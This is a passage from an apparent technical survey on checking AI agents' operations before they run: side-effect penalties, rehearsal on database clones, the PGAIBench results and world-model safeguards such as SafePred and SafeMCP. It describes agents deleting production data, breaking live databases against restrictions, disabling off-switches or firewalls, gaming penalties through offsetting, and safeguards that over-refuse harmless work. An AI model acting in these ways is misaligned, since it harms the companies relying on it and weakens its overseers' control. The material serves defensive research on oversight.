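| Direct dependencies only | 15.8% | 23.5% |
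| With GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.7% | 19.8% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| With Qwen3 Coder Plus | 32.2% | 28.6% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash, three calls | 32.9% | 33.8% |

The models were mainly useful for deleting wrong entries. With a single call, two of the three roughly doubled precision, while recall stayed about the same or fell slightly for all but Qwen. The best version was fast and inexpensive, taking a median of 11 seconds and costing less than one US cent, but it still missed about two-thirds of the consequences in an average bug fix.

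The models varied widely in consistency. Stengg and colleagues ran each test three times, with the models set to behave as predictably as possible. Gemini gave the same list all three times for 262 of the 263 fixes, Qwen for 110 and GPT-5.4 Mini for 57. A gate that relied on one of the less consistent models could block an operation and then pass the same operation on a second try.

There are reasons to expect better results than these. The models were small or cheap, they could not read the projects' source code, and katIA ignores indirect dependencies and anything that arises only while a program runs. The answer key is also uncertain. When the three programmers labelled the same 100 bug fixes, any two agreed on only about half of the consequences, measured as the overlap between their lists. The key also contains only code that developers edited, so code that behaved differently after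 the fix but needed no edit counts as a false alarm.

Results can be far better when the assessor has all the relevant material. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that predicts which written requirements a change affects. Using GPT-4o on two datasets, the tool found 85.7 per cent of the affected requirements, and an analyst had to inspect only 3.0 per cent of all requirements. With added domain knowledge, these figures were 95.8 and 3.4 per cent. Much of what connects requirements is probably in their wording, where a language model can find it, whereas no document records the connection between the car rental firm's database and its export script.

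Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean. It is a poor guide for authorisation because it weights a missed component and a false alarm equally. The Ericsson developers' forecast has an F1 score of 48 per cent. Marking all 136 classes would have scored 82 per cent, because most of them did change, but would not have helped the project decide where to look.

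### Relative reachability and attainable utility

A dependency graph shows where a change might spread, but not whether any damage could be undone. Researchers developed measures that address this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The reward never covers everything that matters. If a robot is rewarded for carrying a box across a room quickly, nothing in the reward discourages it from breaking a vase on the way. Listing every object it must not break would be impractical, so researchers looked for a general penalty for side effects.

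Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state of the environment with a *baseline*, a state that stands for what things would be like without the side effect. They measure how many options the agent has lost relative to that baseline. Let *R(x; y)* be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It is 1 if the environment is already in *y*, 0 if there is no way to get there, and normally lower the more steps it takes. With *s<sub>t</sub>* as the current state, *s′<sub>t</sub>* as the baseline and *S* as the set of all states, relative reachability is

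$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. Suppose a system has ten possible states, six with the customers' bookings and four without, all easy to reach at the start. If an agent deletes the only copy of the bookings, the six states with bookings become unreachable and the penalty is 0.6. If the deletion can be reliably undone, every state remains reachable and the penalty is close to zero.

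An earlier kind of penalty measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline. It reached its maximum with the first irreversible step, so an agent that had broken one vase could break a hundred with no further penalty. The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, but it counts all states equally. Losing the bookings therefore adds no more to the penalty than losing an old log file, if both make the same number of states unreachable.

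Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. *Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a)* is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

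$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

The agent then maximises its task reward *R* minus a scaled penalty:

$$R_{AUP}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s, a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

In an example with invented values, the three auxiliary goals are accepting new bookings, reporting last year's revenue and running tests. If the agent does nothing, it could achieve 10 on each. If it deletes the production volume, it could achieve 4, 0 and 10. The penalty is 6 + 10 + 0 = 16, which is divided by the do-nothing total of 30 to give 0.53. If the deletion earns a task reward of 1 and λ is 0.67, the default used by Turner and colleagues, the deletion is worth 0.64. That is less than a harmless way of finishing the task but more than the zero for doing nothing. An agent with no harmless way to finish the task would therefore delete the volume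 unless λ were above 1.875. As with any penalty, someone has to choose how heavily damage counts against reward.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent can reach its goal either by pushing a crate into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, or by taking a slightly longer path. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve many others. The same is plausible for a company, since it could achieve hardly any of its goals if it lost its main database. The approach is very attractive because it can flag damage that nobody thought to list, which the expected-harm formula leaves out.

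The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that prevents people from switching it off keeps its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would miss that. The penalty on gains would also apply when an agent issues itself a more powerful token. But it also penalises plain improvements, such as adding a second backup.

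### The choice of baseline

Measuring side effects against the agent's starting state, the obvious baseline, can give the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people would make. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference* and demonstrate it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent takes it off the belt. Similarly, an agent that had to keep a bookings table as it found it would have a reason to stop customers from cancelling.

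The second option is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. The agent no longer has to prevent the customer's meal, since it would have happened anyway. But suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase departs from the baseline and incurs a penalty at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. Similarly, an agent that had repaired a crashed payment service might crash it again after collecting its reward.

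Both papers therefore favour a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step only. Each effect then counts once, when the agent causes it. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, combining this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility avoided both interference and offsetting.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent cancels the renewal of a website's security certificate, nothing changes until the certificate expires weeks later, and by then the expired certificate is part of the baseline. An assessment can catch such effects by projecting the future with and without the action and comparing the two. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less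 weight to later differences.

The choice of baseline also affects how an engineer should interpret a rehearsal or a forecast. If a database migration runs for 20 minutes on a live system, the difference between the tables before and after includes every booking customers made or cancelled in the meantime. To isolate the migration's effect, the engineer has to compare the result with what the tables would have contained without it. If a disk is about to fill up, comparing the system after old logs are deleted with the system as it stands shows the lost logs but not the outage that doing nothing would have caused.

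### From gridworlds to language-model agents

All these formulas require values for things that have not happened. Calculating *Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a)* requires knowing what the agent could achieve after an action it has not taken, and calculating relative reachability requires the best route from the current state to every other state. Most of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested planned with perfect models of their gridworlds. One version did not use a model, but it learned its values over 6,000 practice rounds, moving at random in the first 4,000. It also failed the test in which an agent can disable its off-switch, because that effect is delayed.

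A company can't let an agent try random commands on a production database thousands of times. It also can't list every possible state, since a database with only 300 yes-or-no fields has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. It could try to learn a model of its systems from past operations, but the measures would be only as good as the model's predictions, including its predictions for rare and destructive operations, which hardly appear in the records.

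*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by removing the need for the model. It replaces *Q<sub>i</sub>* with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. The main agent proposes a few actions, always including a safe default such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between the overseer's scores for that action and for the default. The system picks the action with the highest value to the agent after subtracting λ times the penalty.

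They also have a way to set λ. The company chooses a target rate α for harmful actions, and after each action the system updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* ranges from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for the worst, and *η* sets the size of the adjustments. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, where weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that was working against them. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that track unethical behaviour, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both tests, the rate of violations came close to the target.

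Without a model, the penalty measures how differently the overseers rate two descriptions, rather than a change in the environment. If the overseers at PocketOS had believed that the volume belonged to staging, they would have rated its deletion much like doing nothing, and the penalty would have been small.

The guarantee also applies only to the average loss. With a target of 5 per cent, one fully harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, so the system allows about one such action in 20. That may be acceptable for faulty code edits that a test will catch, but not for deleted databases. λ rises only after someone notices the harm. If nobody does, the system records a loss of zero and becomes slightly more permissive.

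## Rehearsal on a copy of the system

When the car rental firm previewed its deletion inside a transaction, a trigger sent the payment company requests to close 1,240 real accounts. *Rehearsal* avoids this by running the real operation on a copy of the system. The trigger fires on the copy too, but if the copy has no outside connections, the 1,240 requests fail and no accounts are closed. The failed requests leave entries in a log, which show the assessor that the trigger exists and what requests it sends.

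The main argument for rehearsal is that running an operation reveals effects nobody thought to model. The firm's dependency graph lacked the nightly export, but on a copy of the system with the column renamed, the export would fail as soon as it ran, and invoicing would fail after it. This works only if the copy includes the export and the rehearsal lasts long enough for the export to run.

Engineers have long kept test environments for this purpose, and NIST's catalogue requires one for the most critical systems. But a test environment maintained by hand slowly drifts from the live system, and agents that share one can disturb each other's tests. Newer systems make a fresh copy for each operation and discard it afterwards.

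### Running the rehearsal

A program first copies whatever the operation depends on, which may include a database, files, settings and running processes. It then runs the exact operation the agent proposed on the copy. During the run, it records which rows, files and settings change, and collects *telemetry* (measurements such as response times, error counts and the time queries spend waiting). Finally, it compares the results with preset limits. If the operation is meant to delete about 40 test accounts, the limits might be 50 deleted customers, no deleted bookings and no attempted connections to outside companies. The original command would exceed all three.

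As with the 20-minute migration, comparing the copy before and after the operation would also pick up changes caused by other traffic. The cleanest solution is to make two copies, send both the same traffic and run the operation on only one. This is the stepwise baseline from the research on side effects, but with a real system instead of a simulated one. Two copies cost twice as much as one, and even identical copies will differ slightly in speed.

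The program then discards the copy. If someone authorises the operation, it has to run again on the live system, which may have changed in the meantime. (Some designs hold the rehearsed changes and commit those instead, which is closer to limiting effects than to forecasting them.)

### Copy-on-write

Copying a two-terabyte database in full takes over an hour at 500 megabytes per second. *Copy-on-write* avoids most of that work. The original and the copy start out sharing the same data, and the system duplicates a piece only when one side changes it. An operation that rewrites one gigabyte therefore needs about one gigabyte of extra space, however large the database is.

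The same method works for a program's memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at NVIDIA that copies a running container, which is an isolated bundle of programs and files. The system marks every page of memory, a block of four kibibytes, as read-only. The first time a program writes to a page, the processor raises a fault, and the system makes a private copy of the page before letting the write go ahead. Later writes to that page run at full speed.

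A useful copy must capture the system's files and memory at the same moment. Suppose an agent rehearses a change to a configuration file, and the booking service loads the new settings into memory. If the agent's tools then restore only the file, the service keeps running with the new settings while the file contains the old ones. The next rehearsal would start from a state that the live system was never in. Restoring only the memory causes the reverse problem, because the service then relies on files that no longer match its memory. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that two popular coding agents reset files with the version-control program Git but do not reset running processes.

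DeltaBox restores both files and memory. It collects file changes in a layer above the original files. To make a checkpoint, it freezes that layer and puts an empty one on top, so rolling back only requires switching to an older stack of layers. It also keeps a frozen duplicate of the agent's process, and restores memory by starting a new process from that duplicate. It takes each checkpoint between two actions, when no file is half-written.

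Dong and colleagues replayed recorded sessions in which an agent repaired software by trying alternatives and backtracking. In such sessions, each step changed on average 12.2 per cent of the process memory and about 0.005 per cent of the file data. They compared DeltaBox with two systems that save and restore an entire virtual machine:

| System | Average time to make a checkpoint | Average time to roll back |
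| --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox also makes its checkpoints while the agent is waiting for a reply from the language model, so they cause no delay. Saving and restoring took 41.5 per cent of session time on E2B and 46.3 per cent on CubeSandbox, compared with 1 to 2 per cent on DeltaBox.

DeltaBox is this fast partly because it saves less. Its checkpoints cover the agent's processes and the folder that contains the task's code, but not other files in the same virtual machine. That is reasonable for a coding agent searching for a fix, but less suitable for assessing an unfamiliar command, because the assessor wants to catch any changes outside that folder. For this purpose, it would be worth taking a second per checkpoint to cover the whole machine.

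TimeTravelContainer covers more, since it copies all the processes, files and internal network connections in a container. In a chip-design task, it cut the time to copy the working environment from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. Several copies running at once used 31 to 72 per cent less memory than separate full copies. The NVIDIA group tested it only on chip-design tools, which suit copy-on-write very well because they hold tens or hundreds of gigabytes of mostly unchanging data in memory. The savings would probably be smaller for a busy database.

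*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to services outside the agent's machine. Before taking a snapshot, the system waits for running commands and remote requests to finish and holds back new ones, so that everything it records belongs to the same moment. Taking a snapshot after every action added 1 per cent to the time for nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary full snapshots. For 16 tasks in building and configuring software, it added under 3 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for full snapshots.

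These are all developers' measurements of the speed of their own systems. They make it plausible that rehearsal is fast enough for a company to use it on every operation its agents propose. None of the three groups tested how many harmful operations a rehearsal would stop.

### Branching a database

Some databases can make copy-on-write copies of themselves, called branches. In *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026), DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, had agents create many branches, try changes in them and keep the promising ones. In a search of 1,000 steps, the hosted database Neon completed 33 steps before reaching its limit of 20 active branches. Dolt, which creates branches with little overhead but reads large amounts of data slowly, completed 170 steps in two hours. The accompanying paper, *BranchBench* (2026), reports that most of the systems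 tested could not complete the full benchmark.

Assessing operations before authorisation is much less demanding than this kind of search. If agents propose a thousand operations a day and each rehearsal lasts one minute, the company needs fewer than one branch at a time on average. A limit of 20 branches would matter only when many agents made proposals at once.

The time an operation takes on the branch is harder to reduce. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a database with built-in branching whose developers repeated three workflows with ten times as much data. Two took about three times as long, but the third, which reproduced failures, took 13.5 times as long. Copy-on-write makes the copy quick to create, but it doesn't reduce the number of rows an operation has to read.

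### The PGAIBench experiment

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (November 2026) is the most direct test of rehearsal. PostgresAI sells tools for cloning PostgreSQL databases, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

PostgresAI gave leading language models database administration tasks on live clusters of two machines. One machine, the *primary*, accepts changes, and the other, the *standby*, continuously copies them. Other programs used the databases at the same time, as they would in a real company.

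Acting alone, the models harmed the clusters 13 times. Skill did not prevent this harm. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score in the benchmark, but in one task it violated a restriction on restarting the database, which the circumstances implied, in all five attempts. Three attempts broke a live primary. The other two stopped during rehearsal only because the database crossed a threshold the model had set for checking the result.

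PostgresAI proposes splitting the work among three roles. The "Analyst", a language model, investigates the problem and drafts a change. The "Actor", an ordinary program with fixed rules, rehearses each step on a two-machine clone and stops if something breaks. The "Auditor", a separate language model, reads the evidence from the clone and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back. Only the Actor can change the production database, and it applies only approved steps.

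To test this arrangement, PostgresAI replayed the changes that the models had already made to the primaries:

| | Blocked | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful changes | 12 | 1 |
| Safe or unclassified changes | 1 | 377 |

The clone gate, which used no language model, stopped broken queries, stalls caused by locks, and hung replication. That part of the result is easy to believe, because a query that fails on a faithful copy will nearly always fail on the original.

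The overall figures are weaker evidence than they look. PostgresAI describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample, meaning it scored the arrangement on changes and harms it already knew about, with no separate cases held back for testing. A replay also cannot show how an agent would respond to a rejection. The agent might find a safer method or another harmful one that passes the gate.

Thirteen harms is also a small number. Even if they were independent cases, catching 12 of them would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 99.8 per cent for the true catch rate. Repeated attempts at the same task by the same model are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The group of 378 includes changes that nobody had classified as safe, and approving those is a success only if they were harmless.

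The low number of false alarms is the more encouraging result. At a rate of one in 378, a company whose agents propose a thousand operations a day would get two or three false alarms a day, which one person could easily review. The upper end of the same kind of interval is 1.5 per cent, or 15 a day, which is still manageable. However, PostgresAI's changes came from benchmark tasks, and a company's own mix of operations could produce a different rate.

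The restart task also shows a limit of rehearsal. A restart on a clone normally succeeds, and the telemetry shows a few seconds of downtime. Rehearsal can't show whether the company can tolerate that downtime, because that isn't a property of the database. Someone has to write the acceptable downtime into the limits, or the reviewer has to infer it from the task.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent group seems to have repeated the test of the clone gate, but there is good independent evidence of the problem it is meant to solve. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated systems on 106 scenarios in live PostgreSQL databases. The systems fixed the fault in 19.6 per cent of the 848 runs, but did so within the safety constraints in only 12.4 per cent. If the 19.6 per cent includes every safe repair, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety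 constraint. The best system passed safely in 17.9 per cent of its runs, compared with 93.4 per cent for a human database administrator. *DiagDBench* (2026), which has 454 expert-annotated test cases, also found persistent weaknesses in database agents.

Neither benchmark tested whether rehearsal would have prevented the unsafe repairs. The closest comparison is GuardedAct, which simulates repairs on a simplified copy of an application. It reduced the damage, but it also restricted the types of repair and sent many of them to people, so it is unclear how much the copy helped. The case for rehearsal therefore depends mostly on reasoning about how it works, and on how closely the copy matches the live system.

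### Small tables and long locks

Companies often rehearse on a reduced copy because it is cheaper or because the full data is confidential. PostgresAI gives the example of deleting a table, which takes milliseconds on a test copy with 128 rows. In one of its scenarios, the production table occupies 5.1 tebibytes, and deleting it can stall the standby server, which then falls behind the primary.

GLM-5.3, one of the models that PostgresAI tried as a reviewer, approved a risky change because its rehearsal on a small table finished quickly without errors. The change used the PostgreSQL command SET NOT NULL to make a column mandatory. PostgreSQL normally reads the whole table to check that no row has an empty value in the column. While it reads, it holds an exclusive lock, so no other query can read or change the table. The lock was brief in the rehearsal but would have been dangerous on the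 larger production table.

Suppose the test table has 100,000 rows and the check takes 20 milliseconds. If the production table has two billion rows and PostgreSQL reads them at the same speed, the check takes 400 seconds, and customers cannot use the table for almost seven minutes. The rehearsal was accurate about the test table, and a reviewer could have seen the danger from its report if they knew both row counts and that the time grows with the number of rows.

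A reviewer should therefore ask what determines how long each step takes, not just how long it took. PostgreSQL also has a safer way to add the rule in this case. It can apply the rule only to new and changed rows at first, then check the existing rows later under a weaker lock that lets other work continue. A copy-on-write clone of the full database would show the difference between the two methods, because it has all two billion rows.

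### Missing traffic

A full-sized copy can still mislead if nobody is using it. Many changes to a table need an exclusive lock, even if only for an instant. PostgreSQL grants the lock once earlier queries on the table have finished, and queries that arrive later wait behind the request. The following times are invented:

| Time | What happens on the live system |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | A monthly report starts reading the bookings table |
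| 10:01:00 | The operation requests an exclusive lock and waits for the report |
| 10:01:01 | New bookings start to queue behind the operation |
| 10:05:00 | The report finishes, the operation runs for 20 milliseconds and the queue starts to clear |

Nobody can make a booking for four minutes. On an idle copy, the same operation gets its lock at once and finishes in 20 milliseconds. The safer method of adding a rule does not prevent such an outage, because it also needs the lock briefly.

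PostgresAI ran its clusters under load for this reason. A company can do the same by replaying recorded traffic on the copy, but the recording has to include the monthly report. The number of open connections can matter as well as the number of queries. PostgresAI found that a function that creates temporary tables worked well with no idle connections but caused severe contention with thousands of them.

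Limiting the damage is often easier than reproducing the traffic. PostgreSQL's lock_timeout setting cancels a statement that has waited too long for a lock. With a limit of two seconds, the operation in the table would fail at 10:01:02, and the agent could try again later. A gate can require this setting for every such change, whatever the result of the rehearsal.

Adding traffic makes the copy more realistic but its telemetry noisier. Response times vary, and queries occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the operation. PostgresAI found that evidence from the clone helped most reviewing models dismiss false alarms, but Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to the noise and blocked almost everything.

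Suppose a reviewer looks at 40 independent measurements, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking abnormal when nothing is wrong. At least one will look abnormal in 87 per cent of harmless rehearsals, so a reviewer that refuses a change because of any abnormal reading will refuse most harmless changes. A second copy without the operation shows how much the measurements vary on their own. If response times reach 15 milliseconds on both copies, the operation is probably not the cause.

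### Replicas with their own work

Many companies run extra copies of their database, called *read replicas*, to answer queries that would otherwise slow down the primary database. The replicas hold the same data as the primary but may handle a very different workload.

An index lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. Each index takes up space and slows down changes, so deleting unused ones is routine maintenance. PostgreSQL counts how often queries use each index, but keeps a separate count on each machine. If the website runs its searches on a replica, an index those searches rely on can have a count of zero on the primary.

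Grok 4.7 made this mistake in the experiment. It deleted indexes that looked unused on the primary, and the deletion spread to a read replica, where the queries that needed them became extremely slow. Checks that covered only the primary missed the damage. Rehearsing on a two-machine clone would also have missed it unless someone had sent the replica's usual queries to the second machine.

Some settings have to match between machines. If an administrator raises PostgreSQL's limit on locks per transaction on the primary first, the standby stops applying changes until someone restarts it with a limit at least as high. A rehearsal on a single machine cannot show this because it has no standby. On a two-machine clone, the problem appears immediately, without any traffic beyond what the check itself creates. The number and arrangement of the machines is therefore one of the easier things to reproduce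 correctly.

### Services that nobody can copy

A company can copy its own database but not its payment processor, its email provider or its customers' inboxes. If the copy keeps its network connections, a rehearsal can charge real cards and send real emails. If the company cuts those connections, the rehearsal shows that the operation tried to contact the payment processor, but not what the processor would have done.

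Cutting the connections can also end the rehearsal early. If the firm's trigger treats a failed request as an error, PostgreSQL cancels the whole deletion, and the assessor never sees the effect on the bookings. The usual remedy is a stand-in that returns a plausible reply, but the rest of the rehearsal is then reliable only if the engineer who wrote the stand-in guessed the reply correctly.

After a rollback, DeltaBox repeats harmless requests, such as downloading a package, but it does not undo remote effects, such as a change to a database. Planarian records how to reverse each remote change. Before rows are deleted from a remote database, for example, it saves them so that a rollback can restore them. It refuses any request it has no method for reversing. The prototype can reverse only database statements.

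Reversing a change differs from rehearsing it because the real service carries out the operation first, so another program could read the altered data before the rollback. Guo, Chen and colleagues assume that nobody else is using the part of the service that the agent can see and change, which is often false for a production database. Planarian blocks a separate copy of the agent's environment from using a remote service unless that service can create its own branch.

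The deletion at PocketOS was an operation of this kind. PocketOS could have copied its database and every program that used it, but Railway's software carried out the deletion. To rehearse the deletion, it would have needed a copy of the relevant part of Railway's platform, which only Railway could have provided.

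## Prediction of consequences by language models

Without needing a copy of Railway's platform, a language model that had read Railway's manual could have described what the PocketOS deletion would do. A language model used this way serves as a *world model*, which predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and a proposed action. Language models can do this because their training text includes manuals, command output, error messages and many accounts of computer problems.

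Prediction can therefore be used where calculation and rehearsal can't. A shopping website has no dry-run mode for its "Buy now" button, and few settings windows list the consequences of pressing OK. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that it helps to query a world model before calling an outside tool, because each call changes a state that the agent cannot see.

A language model can also predict harm that appears only later, as with the cancelled certificate renewal. A dry run or an hour's rehearsal would reveal no problem, but browsers would start blocking visitors a few weeks later. The model can foresee this because the same thing has happened to many other websites.

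### From simulated tools to simulated computers

Ruan, Dong and colleagues built ToolEmu in 2023 to test agents without giving them real tools. When an agent called a tool, a language model wrote a reply the tool might have given. Another language model read the whole session and graded how risky the agent's behaviour was. An emulator can invent replies that no real tool would give, so people also checked how many of the failures were realistic. ToolEmu was meant for testing agents before release, but the same method can assess an operation before it is authorised if the model predicts the tool's reply before the real tool acts.

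ToolEmu relied on a general-purpose model to play the tools. Alibaba's Qwen Team has since trained models specifically to play the environment, and describes them in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). They cover terminals, software projects, web search, tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, Android phones, browsers and desktops. The training data came from more than ten million recorded sessions. The model predicts the environment's next output as

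$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

Here *c* describes the environment at the start, including the installed software and free disk space. The model also receives the outputs so far, *o*, and the actions so far, *a*, ending with the proposed one. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts from the size of the data that the script will run out of memory, then writes the error message the agent would see.

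The Qwen Team tested its models by recording five leading models working on nine established benchmarks, then having a judging model compare each predicted output with the real one. Its models predicted better than the leading general-purpose ones by this measure, which the team designed.

The team uses the simulator mainly to train agents, for which a plausible output is often good enough. If the simulator gets the free disk space wrong, the agent can still learn what to do when a disk fills up. But an assessor has to know how much space is left on the particular machine the operation would change.

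### How SafePred assesses an action

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) places a world model between a computer and an agent that operates it through the screen, as a person would. In an example from the paper, an agent is setting up the programming language Python for a project that needs a different version from the one installed. The agent proposes to change the computer's own version, although it could instead create a virtual environment, which is a separate Python installation for one project.

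SafePred would assess the proposal as follows:

1. The world model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, a list of safety policies, the agent's current plan and its recent steps (up to seven in the experiments).
2. It predicts the immediate result in words. Here, the new version installs and the project's code runs.
3. It predicts the longer-term effect, such as whether the action advances the task, leads away from it, or creates an obstacle that nobody can reverse. Here, the package manager and other services that need the old version stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system.
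4. It lists the policies that these outcomes would violate and explains why.
5. A fixed rule converts the violated policies into a risk score, *r*.
6. The action may run if *r* is no higher than a threshold, τ. Otherwise, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

A check that looks only at the present action would probably pass the Python change, because it solves the immediate problem. SafePred has a good chance of catching it, because the change would break most computers of that kind in the same way and many people have written about the failure. The world model could not draw on such accounts for the car rental firm's nightly export, which no text mentions.

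A language model extracts the policies from an organisation's own safety documents and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. This rule also catches behaviour that is harmless at each step, such as an agent repeating a click that does nothing.

The explanation in the last step can lead the agent to a safer method. In one case, an agent was about to enter a made-up password at an administrator prompt. The world model flagged a risk that the password could end up in logs or scripts, and the agent stopped and waited for a person to type the real one. The published algorithm limits the agent's attempts but does not specify what happens when they run out, so a company that used SafePred as a gate would have to make it refuse the action at that point.

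### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions for the agent. The agent used GPT-4o. SafePred and HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against policies without forecasting, both used Qwen3-Max, a stronger model. In the table, a task is "safe" if the agent complied with the policies throughout.

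| Safeguard | OS-Harm, safe | OS-Harm, safe and completed | WASP, safe | WASP, safe and completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 15.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies added to the prompt | 92.0% | 14.0% | 89.3% | 58.3% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 23.0% | 92.9% | 67.9% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 34.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

SafePred was the safest on both benchmarks, and the agent completed more tasks with it than without it. Safeguards don't usually increase task completion, and the planning advice probably explains much of the increase.

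The results are weaker evidence that SafePred can foresee delayed harm, because only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks and the agent was already safe in 41 of them with no safeguard. It was safe in all 44 with SafePred. The general safety prompt also made all 44 safe, but the agent then completed only one. The published completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, 35 per cent, repeats its overall rate. The other figures imply 25 per cent, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 for the agent with no safeguard.

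Forecasting made little difference to how well SafePred recognised unsafe steps. On recorded WASP sessions, it labelled 90.6 per cent of steps correctly, compared with 89.5 per cent for HarmonyGuard and 89.4 per cent for a model that only classifies text. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the safe steps.

The agent completed 35 and 38 per cent of the OS-Harm tasks with the two best world models, and between 19 and 24 per cent with the others, about the same as with no safeguard. Chen and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often misclassified reasonable exploration as high risk unless they had extra training. An agent looking for a setting has to open several menus, and an assessor that rates each of these steps as high risk will stop it from finishing.

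Chen and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model on about 1,400 predictions by stronger models. It raised the share of OS-Harm tasks that the agent handled safely to 94 per cent, but the training predictions came from OS-Harm too, so this is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar tasks. With Qwen3-Max, SafePred took about three times as long as the unguarded agent and used 86 per cent more text.

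### Other forecasts in words

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to phones, where one tap can buy something or delete a message. From a screenshot and a proposed tap, a world model describes the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. An assessment takes only about 1.7 seconds because the model doesn't draw the screen. The model answered 76.2 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 83.2 per cent for people.

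Yu and colleagues report scores that combine missed dangers with unnecessary refusals, from which the separate rates can be calculated. With SeerGuard, an agent using the small model Qwen3-VL completed about 13 per cent of the high-risk tasks, down from 43 per cent, but refused about 17 per cent of the low-risk tasks, up from almost none. On recorded phone sessions, the figures imply that SeerGuard flagged 81 of 102 unsafe sessions and 41 of 102 safe ones. With that many false alarms, a person who had to review every alarm would soon stop reading them carefully.

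A forecast can also restrict what an agent does next. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the world model on the server that supplies an agent's tools. The model uses the session so far to predict the state that a proposed call would lead to, and the server blocks the call if that state is unsafe. If the state is "critical", meaning that nothing has gone wrong yet but an available tool could cause a disaster, the server lets the call run but removes the dangerous tools from the agent's next list.

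An agent with administrator access might turn off a firewall to keep its connection open. If the agent has no tool for turning off the firewall, it can still open the one port it needs.

On 144 ToolEmu instructions, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 but lowered its task completion score from 0.25 to 0.22. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered its task completion score more, from 0.54 to 0.42. SafeMCP was trained on tools from ToolEmu, so these results show how it performs in a familiar environment. The agents tested are also several generations old.

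Sometimes the fact that makes an operation dangerous appears much earlier in the session and not in the command itself. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has set up lighting software that works with version 580 of a graphics driver. To train a model, the agent later plans to install version 590, which would break the lighting software.

Their model, Vanguard, reads the user's request and the session so far, writes a summary of what is likely to happen next, and then judges whether the session is safe. In training, it earns a reward for each summary:

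$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S, s) + \lambda u$$

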